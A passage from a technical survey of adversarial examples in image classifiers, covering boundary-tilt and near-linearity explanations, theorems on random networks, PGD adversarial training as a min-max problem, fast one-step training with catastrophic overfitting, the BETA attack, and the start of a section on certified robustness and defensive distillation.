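Their second example is a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learns weights close to zero on the left and equal weights on the right. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

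The disagreement depends on how well the weights match the images. If the boundary is at w·x = 0, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that brings an image to it has size |w·x|/(m·n). In the black-and-white example, thousands of pixels all change the score in the same direction, so the score grows as fast with n as the shift does. In the CIFAR-10 calculation above, the signs of the weights had nothing to do with the image. The score then grows only like √n, so the required perturbation shrinks as n increases. The linear argument therefore needs the extra premise that the classifier's weights match the images only weakly.

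Tanay and Griffin also doubt that the linear classifiers of 2014 suffered from the same problem as deep networks. The perturbations for 3s and 7s were plainly visible and looked roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7. Those for GoogLeNet were invisible in the image and, viewed on their own, looked like meaningless fine-grained noise.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

In their own explanation, images in a dataset vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's boundary can separate the classes correctly and still lie very close to the images if it tilts towards directions in which they barely vary.

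In a two-dimensional example, two classes have their centres at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the data vary only horizontally. A vertical boundary halfway between the classes is at distance 1 from each centre. If the boundary is rotated about the origin by an angle θ, it still separates the classes perfectly, but its distance from each centre shrinks to cos θ, which is about 0.1 at 84 degrees. At this angle, the shortest path from (1, 0) across the boundary is almost entirely vertical and leaves the horizontal coordinate at 0.99. Someone who judges by that coordinate, the only one that distinguishes the classes, would see no reason to change the label.

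Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line that joins the average images of the two classes. They also calculate that a large tilt can have little effect on accuracy. In their example, the data follow a normal distribution, with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes only 0.2% of the labels, but reduces a typical point's distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

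A theorem in the textbook by Petersen and Zech covers both the tilted boundary and the black-and-white images. Suppose that the true labels also come from a linear classifier. Let D_true and D_learned be an image's distances from the true boundary and the learned one, and let φ be the angle between the two weight vectors. If the image is correctly classified, then stepping just across the learned boundary by the shortest route produces an adversarial example whenever

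D_true > D_learned · |cos φ|.

For the black-and-white images, the two boundaries coincide, so both sides of the condition are equal and it fails. In the two-dimensional example, the condition becomes 1 > cos²θ, which holds for any tilt. The perturbation is small when D_learned is small.

Tanay and Griffin attribute a classifier's tilt to overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training images. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and trained two support vector machines. The first had suitable regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every training image, and it tilted by about 3 degrees. The second, trained without regularisation, classified every training image correctly, including the noise, and tilted by 87 degrees. Barely visible, noisy perturbations like those for GoogLeNet could fool this second classifier, even though it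 was still linear.

With real 3s and 7s, the tilt grew from about 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees under the weakest. Error on test digits was lowest at an intermediate tilt, so some tilt improved accuracy, but tilting further made the classifier easier to fool without improving accuracy. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have a nonlinear version of this excess tilt, and that the right regularisation might correct it.

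They found that regularisation prevented the tilt only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. When they first rescaled the data so that it varied equally in every direction, the classifier still got 98.5% of test digits right, but a perturbation with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its answer, because the rescaling had magnified directions that contained only rounding errors. Deep networks transform their inputs many times, and nobody knew how to regularise them in a way that took account of distances between images.

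Transfer is a more serious problem for the overfitting hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues had already asked why several overfitted models should make the same mistakes, and in the 2013 experiments some perturbations transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Tilt can still be consistent with transfer if overfitting isn't its only cause. A direction in which images vary only slightly may still help to predict the class, and networks trained on different samples could all learn to use it.

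*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt of the decision boundary. In its experiments, perturbed images stayed closer to the set of natural images when the network was adversarially trained, and closer still when the training used a stronger attack. The conjecture implies this result, because without the tilt an attacker has to move an image in directions in which real images vary.

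### Networks with random weights

The linear argument's missing premise is that the weights match the image only weakly. This almost always holds if the weights are random. Consider a linear score f(x) = w·x, where w points in a random direction. The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖. In n dimensions this is typically about ‖x‖/√n, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed vector. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of the image's length. If the pixel values are around 0.5, the distance is also about 0.5, the same as the ℓ2 budget on the RobustBench leaderboard.

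Several theorems extend this estimate to neural networks with random weights, which networks have before training. Each network has a single output f(x), whose sign gives the class. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a three-step proof, and each step holds with high probability. The constants a and C don't depend on the number of inputs, and every input value is between -1 and 1.

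1. The output is not large: |f(x)| ≤ a.
2. The gradient at x is not small: its length is at least C.
3. The gradient hardly changes nearby: within a distance of 2a/C from x, it differs from the gradient at x by at most C/3.

The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 everywhere in that ball. Starting at x and following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative. If the output is negative, following the gradient uphill makes it positive. The distance 2a/C stays fixed as the number of inputs grows, while the length of a typical input grows like √n, so the perturbation is of order ‖x‖/√n.

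The third step involves near-linearity, since a function with a constant gradient is exactly linear. This step is also the hardest to prove, and the theorems differ mainly in the networks for which researchers have proved it.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks of fixed depth in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that the gradient's norm stays large enough for an attack, though not that the gradient stays nearly constant. A small change to the input switches few units on or off, and the weights of the units that remain active keep the gradient from vanishing. Following the gradient in very small steps therefore changes the sign of the output within a distance of ‖x‖/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, unlike explanations based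 on the geometry of the data, in which every classifier for the task is vulnerable. Daniely and Schacham are more interested in cases where a robust classifier exists, because people evidently can classify images robustly.

Six months later, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough for networks with one hidden layer. For inputs of length √n, the gradient changes by only about 1/√n per unit of distance. The attacker has to move only a distance that doesn't grow with n, so the gradient changes little along the way. For smooth activation functions, the theorem covers hidden layers of almost any width less than exponential in n. For ReLU, the hidden layer has to be somewhat wider than the input, and the upper limit on its width is lower.

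Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a "theoretical confirmation" of the 2014 hypothesis. They add that for ReLU networks one could replace the gradient with a direction that depends only on the weights, so a single direction works for most inputs. Universal perturbations therefore exist even in untrained networks. In simulations with more than 50 inputs and more than 50 hidden units, one gradient step changed the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but the deeper ones had to be larger before the attack always succeeded.

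Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the result for any fixed number of layers, as long as no layer is vastly wider than another. They also showed that if the depth grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function, whose sign no small perturbation will change. According to Daniely and Mehalel, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) then removed the conditions on width.

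All these networks are fully connected, meaning that each unit has its own weight for every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers are often convolutional and apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In a convolutional layer, the full weight matrix has many repeated entries, so the usual theorems about random matrices don't apply directly. Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier transform to break the matrix into many small blocks, one or two for each spatial frequency. They show that no block is likely to stretch its input by more than a constant factor, which limits how fast the gradient can change.

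Their theorem of February 2026 states that one gradient step of constant length changes the sign with at least 95% probability. If most input values are well away from zero, that length is of order ‖x‖/√n, which is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier requires it. An earlier theorem by Daniely also covered convolutional networks, but it used larger perturbations and gave no method for finding them. The new theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a very large number of image positions and layers that don't widen much from one to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

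These theorems measure perturbations in ℓ2, whereas the 2014 argument used ℓ∞. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, calculated how far an ℓ∞ perturbation can move the output of a random ReLU network. For wide networks without bias terms, the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant is proportional to n·√(1 + ln L), where n is the number of inputs and L is the number of hidden layers. Like ε·m·n, it grows linearly with n. Depth matters much less, since going from 1 hidden layer to 100 multiplies the constant by only about 2.4.

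### From random weights to trained ones

A random network assigns labels arbitrarily, so the theorems show only that its answers are unstable. Training changes the quantities the proofs depend on. Fitting the weights to the images tends to make the output larger, and it may also make the gradient longer or more variable. No theorem of this kind can hold for every trained network, because the classifier in the black-and-white example is trained and has no adversarial examples. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

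The gap is smallest for extremely wide networks, whose weights can stay close to their random starting values throughout training. Dirksen and colleagues report that others have extended Lipschitz bounds from random to trained networks in this setting, but only for smooth activation functions. They leave ReLU to future work.

One can check the condition directly for a particular ReLU network, trained or not. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Petersen and Zech prove that a correctly classified image x has an adversarial example at a distance of just over |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, provided that no change of that size moves the image out of its region or changes its true class. The regions may be too small for the theorem to apply, but the attack can still work if the gradient changes little from one region to the next.

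Experiments on trained networks mostly agree with the linear account. FGSM fooled the 2014 maxout network on 89.4% of digits, which would have been impossible if the network's gradient had pointed in unrelated directions a short distance from each image. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using images scaled to a length of 28 so that the estimate ‖x‖/√n equals 1. Gradient descent found adversarial examples for most images at a distance of a few units.

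Networks trained on FGSM images are the clearest exception. They resist a single step along the gradient but not an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step. Their gradient must therefore change considerably within the ε-ball, so near-linearity can't explain why they still have adversarial examples.

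## Defence as a saddle-point problem, from 2015

The networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained in 2014 resisted little besides the one attack used in their training. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers restated the aim of training, without reference to any particular attack, as finding parameters for which even the worst perturbation in the ε-ball does little harm. The best-known training method does this approximately. Critics have since found faults in the theory behind the method, but correcting them has changed the measured robustness less than one might expect.

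### Preparing for the worst case

Robust optimisation deals with decisions that depend on data nobody knows exactly. Suppose a driver can take either of two roads to the airport. The motorway usually takes 20 minutes but sometimes takes 60, while the back road always takes between 30 and 35. A driver who must not miss a flight compares the worst cases and takes the back road. The possible travel times form the uncertainty set, and the rule is to choose the decision whose worst outcome over that set is best, regardless of how likely each outcome is.

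The statistician Abraham Wald wrote about minimising the maximum risk in 1945, and Aharon Ben-Tal, Laurent El Ghaoui and Arkadi Nemirovski published a textbook on robust optimisation in 2009. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) applied robust optimisation to neural networks. They point out that the best solution for one set of measurements can become very poor, or break a constraint, if the measurements change slightly. The uncertainty set, which contains the changes a decision must withstand, has to be limited because no decision does well under arbitrary changes.

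Guarding against bad data often amounts to penalising large weights. In linear regression, one chooses weights z to make the error ‖Az − b‖ small, where A holds the measurements and b the values to predict. If an adversary can add any matrix of size up to γ to A, the worst-case error is exactly ‖Az − b‖ + γ‖z‖. The second term penalises large weights, as does ridge regression, which statisticians use for other reasons.

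For a neural network, the decision is the choice of parameters, and each training image has its own uncertainty set, such as the ε-ball around it. Shaham and colleagues alternated between moving each image one step in the direction that raised the loss fastest and updating the parameters using only the altered images. With an ℓ∞ ball, the first step is FGSM, so the adversarial training of 2014 is a variant of their method.

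They first collected 1,203 altered MNIST digits that an ordinary network misclassified. After retraining with ℓ∞ perturbations, the network classified 79.96% of them correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary test digits rose from 99.09% to 99.33%. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network correctly classified 65.01% of 1,712 such images. However, both sets of images were made to fool the original networks, and the only new attack on the retrained ones was FGSM. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) noticed a reported accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7. That can't be genuine robustness, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

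### The min-max formula

Mądry and colleagues write the trainer's problem as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered image, with its original label.
- S is the set of allowed perturbations, usually the ε-ball.
- The maximum picks the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. This is the inner maximisation, and each image has its own.
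- E is the average over the images and labels that the classifier will meet. In practice the trainer averages over the training set.
- The minimum picks the parameters for which this average is lowest. This is the outer minimisation.

The order matters. The maximum comes inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, as in the white-box threat model.

If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, hardly any image has an adversarial example in S, whatever method the attacker uses. A misclassified image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because its correct class has a probability of at most one half. If the average worst-case loss is 0.01, at most 0.01/0.69, or about 1.4%, of images can have a perturbation in S that causes misclassification. The trainer can't observe this average directly, because the training set is only a sample and any attack that fails to find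 the true maximum gives a loss that is too low.

Most earlier work can be described as an approximate solution to either the inner or the outer problem. FGSM takes one step towards the inner maximum, and the 2013 attack on malware detectors took many. Training on random noise uses a random perturbation in place of the maximum. Training on FGSM images solves the outer problem after replacing the loss with a linear approximation, and training on perturbations from several attacks searches S more thoroughly.

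Researchers call this a saddle-point problem, though there may be no saddle point. A saddle point is a pair (θ, δ) from which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. If the loss were convex in θ and concave in δ, such a pair would exist under mild conditions, and the loss would be the same whichever side moved first. The loss of a neural network is neither. Even a loss as simple as (θ − δ)², with both numbers between −1 and 1, has no saddle point. If the defender moves first, the best choice is θ = 0, and the attacker replies with δ = 1 or δ = −1 for a loss of 1. If the attacker moves first, the defender sets θ = δ and the loss is 0.

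The min-max problem still makes sense in such cases, because every θ has a definite worst-case loss and the trainer can look for a θ that makes it low, but there is no guarantee of finding the best one. In the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher quotes a theorem by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis that, without convexity and concavity, even deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard.

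### A linear classifier, worked through

The inner problem has an exact solution for a two-class linear classifier. Take weights w = (2, −1), no added constant, and an example x = (0.6, 0.2) with label y = +1. The score is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0, which is correct because it is positive. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·score)), is the two-class version of the usual loss for neural networks. For this example, it rises as the score falls, so the attacker wants the lowest score possible.

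Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker lowers the first input, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. The best perturbation is δ = (−ε, +ε), which reduces the score by ε(2 + 1) = 3ε.

| ε | Worst input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.80 |

The classifier withstands every perturbation of size 0.2 but not every one of size 0.4. The limit is ε = 1/3, where the score reaches zero.

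The trainer now has to change w so that the worst-case loss falls. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed in 2014, this loss has a closed form:

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y·(w·x))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 3. For y = +1, its gradient with respect to w is

−p·(x − ε·sign(w)),

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class at the worst input. The expression in brackets is the worst input itself. The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient of the loss, taken at the worst input instead of the original one.

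At ε = 0.2, p is about 0.40 and the worst input is (0.4, 0.4), so the gradient is about (−0.16, −0.16). Subtracting this gradient from the weights changes them to (2.16, −0.84) and raises the worst-case score from 0.40 to 0.53. An ordinary training step, which uses the gradient at the unaltered example, gives weights of about (2.16, −0.95). Its worst-case score is lower, at 0.49, because the second weight stays larger in magnitude and the attacker can exploit that.

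The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles ℓ1 weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. But weight decay adds its penalty to the loss and keeps applying it however well the model does. Here the term is inside the logarithm, next to the score, so it has little effect once the model classifies an example with a wide margin. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, was already too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training images.

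### Searching for the worst perturbation

A deep network's loss curves, so no formula gives its worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues search for it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which works as follows under an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ inside the ε-ball.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ.
3. Add α to each value of δ where the gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative. The step size α is smaller than ε.
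4. Clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and every value of x + δ to the valid range for an image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Each step is a small FGSM step from wherever the last one ended, so the search can follow the loss as it bends. The clipping in step 4 is the projection: it moves δ to the nearest point of the ball. (The attack climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be a better word. The usual name treats it as descent on the negative loss.)

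Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses from different starting points around images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the loss has many local maxima. In 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values after a few steps. They then took five images from each dataset and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers.

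The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Each image therefore has many different perturbations that produce nearly the same high loss.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks. They compare the restriction to gradient-based attacks to cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. As they acknowledge, the experiment can't rule out a higher maximum in some small region that gradients rarely lead to. It also repeated one method 100,000 times with one loss function, so it is weaker evidence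 about attacks that maximise something else.

### The training loop and Danskin's theorem

PGD adversarial training puts this search inside ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the loop:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run N steps of PGD on each image against the current network.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, at the altered images.
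4. Move the parameters a short way against this gradient.
5. Discard the perturbations and take the next batch.

Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each pass through the data. This loop computes N for the attack and one for the update. With seven steps, a pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 400,000 gradient computations instead of 50,000. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network took about 80 hours to train. They ran PGD only once per image in each pass, since the image would get a new random starting point in the next pass.

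Step 3 uses the rule from the linear example, which is to find the worst input and take the ordinary gradient there. Danskin's theorem of 1966 gives general conditions under which this is correct. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over all δ in S. If S is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient, and only one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then the gradient of φ at θ equals the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed. The worst perturbation may shift as θ changes, but to first order the shift does not affect the loss.

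If several perturbations tie for the maximum, the theorem guarantees only that φ changes in a direction h at the largest of the rates at which the tied losses change in that direction. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless stated a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations always lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) disproved this corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*.

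Cevher (2023) illustrates the mistake with a one-dimensional case in his lectures, *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ is a maximiser. For δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so by the corollary moving left should lower |θ|, but |θ| rises in both directions. The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and the mistake was to infer from this that it must fall in the opposite direction.

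In that case no step could have helped, because |θ| was already at its minimum. With two parameters, the rule can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step along (−2, −1), against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, at a rate of 1. A step along (0, −1) would have lowered both losses.

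Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi, which finds such a step. It collects several of the worst perturbations for each image and, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), uses this finite set to approximate the steepest direction of descent over all maximisers. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose faster early in training and fluctuated less than with PGD in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling the values between layers. PGD training still did better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which most image networks have, and the researchers say that current theory can't explain why.

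Cevher, who worked on the DDi paper, tells students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. One likely reason is that exact ties are rare. If one perturbation gives even a slightly higher loss than all the others, Danskin's theorem applies, and a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss. With the near-ties that Mądry and colleagues found, a step can still fail to lower the worst-case loss if it is long enough for another perturbation to become the worst one.

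The theorem also assumes that the attacker has found a true maximum, which PGD can't guarantee. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so training at least makes progress against that set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a wrong solution to the inner maximisation gives a zero gradient, so training stops too early.

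### What PGD training achieved in 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with 40 PGD steps at ε = 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Under a single 40-step run, it classified 93.2% correctly. With ordinary training, the same network fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

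The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps at ε = 8/255 and two versions of the same network, one with layers ten times wider than the other.

| CIFAR-10 network and training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, trained on FGSM images | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, trained on PGD images | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
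| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, trained on FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, trained on PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, which Mądry and colleagues called significant "but still far from satisfactory". The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%, a drop that researchers have studied closely since 2018. All the robustness figures are upper bounds, and other researchers later tested the models with stronger attacks.

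Robust classification seems to need a larger network than ordinary classification. A simple boundary may be enough to separate the images of two classes, but a robust classifier has to separate the cubes of allowed perturbations around them, which can require a much more complicated one. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks learned to classify ordinary digits, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. In larger ones, the worst-case loss fell as the network grew. On CIFAR-10, a wider network helped mainly with unaltered images, raising accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on those and by 2.1 under PGD attack.

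The success on MNIST owes much to the images, which are almost entirely black and white. Mądry and colleagues found that the trained network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. These filters set every pixel below some threshold to zero, which erases small perturbations of dark pixels. Such thresholding would destroy much of the information in a colour photograph. It also did not fully explain the network's robustness on MNIST. When the researchers built these features into networks by hand and trained them in the ordinary way, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

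### Why a single step fails

The networks trained on FGSM images had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, worse than networks with no adversarial training. They were also more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones, even though FGSM is meant to make images harder to classify. Researchers call this label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

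The failure comes from curvature in the loss. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image to pick one corner of the cube, and training lowers the loss at that corner. In a deep network, training can do this by curving the loss so that the gradient at the original image points to a harmless corner, while perturbations elsewhere in the cube still fool the network. When ε is small, the loss has less room to curve, and Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM then ends up close to where PGD does and is a reasonable attack to train on.

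Most researchers gave up on one-step training after this. In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that it can work if the step starts from a random point in the ε-ball. They also borrowed techniques from DAWNBench, a fast-training competition, including lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

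| Training method (all with the speed-ups) | Unaltered images | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
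| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Free" training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes the gradients for the image and the parameters together and repeats each batch several times.

Wong and colleagues conclude that their method is as effective as PGD training. It matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a different network. But PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in a little over an hour, 4.6 points more than the best one-step result. Much of the reduction from 80 hours to 12 minutes therefore comes from the general speed-ups. The rest comes from the one-step attack, which makes the network somewhat less robust. On ImageNet, the fast method reached 43% at ε = 2/255 in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours for free training.

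In both settings that scored 0.00%, nearly all the training perturbations lie at corners of the cube. A step of 8/255 from the original image ends at a corner, and so does a step of 16/255 from anywhere in the cube, after clipping. With a random start and a shorter step, many values end up inside the cube, so the network trains on more varied perturbations.

The early-stopping result shows that the first of these networks was fairly robust for a while before losing its robustness. Wong and colleagues named this collapse catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD dropping to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test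 images that also affects PGD training.

A random start reduces the risk of a collapse but doesn't remove it. Researchers have since tried stronger noise without clipping, step sizes that adapt to each image, extra penalties in the loss, and starting each attack from perturbations saved earlier in training. They still don't agree on what causes the collapse. The 2025 study of cross-class features found that a collapsing network forgets almost all the patterns that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a planted pattern that a network has learned to respond to. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) attributes the collapse to drift in the network's weights.

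### Maximising loss is not maximising error

Users of a classifier care about errors, but the min-max formula uses the loss instead, because gradient methods need a quantity that varies smoothly. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that this substitution is sound for the trainer but not for the attacker. The loss, suitably scaled, is never less than the error, so reducing the loss far enough also reduces the error. But an attacker who increases the loss may still cause no errors.

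Their example compares two outputs that an attacker could bring about. With ten classes, of which the first is correct, they could be:

- Output A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, and the loss is 2.21.
- Output B gives the correct class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51 and the rest nothing. The prediction is wrong, and the loss is 0.71.

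An attacker who maximises the loss chooses A and misses a successful attack.

Every error, including those in output B, has a loss of at least 0.69. If the true maximum of the loss for an image is below that, no allowed perturbation can cause an error. The guarantee in the min-max formula therefore holds when the worst-case loss is close to zero, and Robey and colleagues go too far in saying that the substitution "voids all guarantees" on robustness. The guarantee is of little use when the loss is high for many images, as on CIFAR-10, and there the choice of what the attacker maximises can matter.

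Their remedy gives the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximises

f_j(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ),

the lead of class j over the correct class. The attacker then keeps the perturbation with the largest lead. If this lead is positive, the perturbation is an adversarial example. If even the largest possible lead is zero or negative, the image has none. This objective is equivalent to maximising the error, and it has useful gradients, though the search can still get stuck at a local maximum. The trainer goes on minimising the usual loss, at the perturbation that the attacker found. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Here the two players pursue different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

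The resulting attack is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". Robey and colleagues ran it on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks and compared it with AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks on RobustBench. BETA took 30 steps from one starting point, while AutoAttack combined four attacks with more steps and several restarts. BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. A targeted version of PGD with adaptive step sizes, already part of AutoAttack, did as well as BETA or very slightly better, so BETA's main advantage is its simplicity.

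They compared training with PGD and training with BETA on a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The table gives the robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 of the best and last versions of each network during training.

| Training method | Unaltered images (best) | 40-step PGD (best / last) | BETA attack (best / last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 45.91% / 39.45% | 43.64% / 40.21% |
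| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 45.22% / 45.00% | 44.54% / 44.36% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 49.20% / 48.70% | 46.91% / 45.90% |

The PGD network lost more than six points of accuracy under PGD between its best version and its last, while the BETA networks lost almost nothing. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the attacker the wrong objective. But keeping the best version avoids most of this loss, and the best versions from the two ten-step methods scored about the same, 44.36% and 44.32%, against a PGD attack with adaptive step sizes. BETA also runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes, so ten steps of BETA need about nine times as many gradient computations as ten steps of PGD. On ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, a full BETA attack on every training image would need far more.

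## Testing and proving robustness, from 2016

PGD training teaches a network to resist the perturbations that PGD finds, which may not be the worst in the ε-ball. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, but researchers can bound it from below and above. An attack finds a perturbation with a certain loss, so the maximum is at least that high. A proof gives an upper bound on the loss for every perturbation in the ball.

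For robust accuracy the two bounds swap places, because a high loss goes with low accuracy:

share of images with a certificate ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share still correct under attack.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report results for an MNIST network whose designers had proved that it classifies at least 93.32% of test digits correctly under any perturbation allowed at ε = 0.3. The strongest attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 digits are neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. Most networks have no useful proven lower bound, so their robustness can only be estimated from attacks, and these estimates have often been far too high.

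### Defensive distillation

In 2016 one of the most promising defences was defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method changes how a network converts its class scores z into probabilities. Normally the probability of class i is proportional to e^(zᵢ). Distillation uses e^(zᵢ/T), where T is called the temperature, and a high T spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. Training has four steps:

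1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Use it to label every training image with probabilities, such as 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these labels, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

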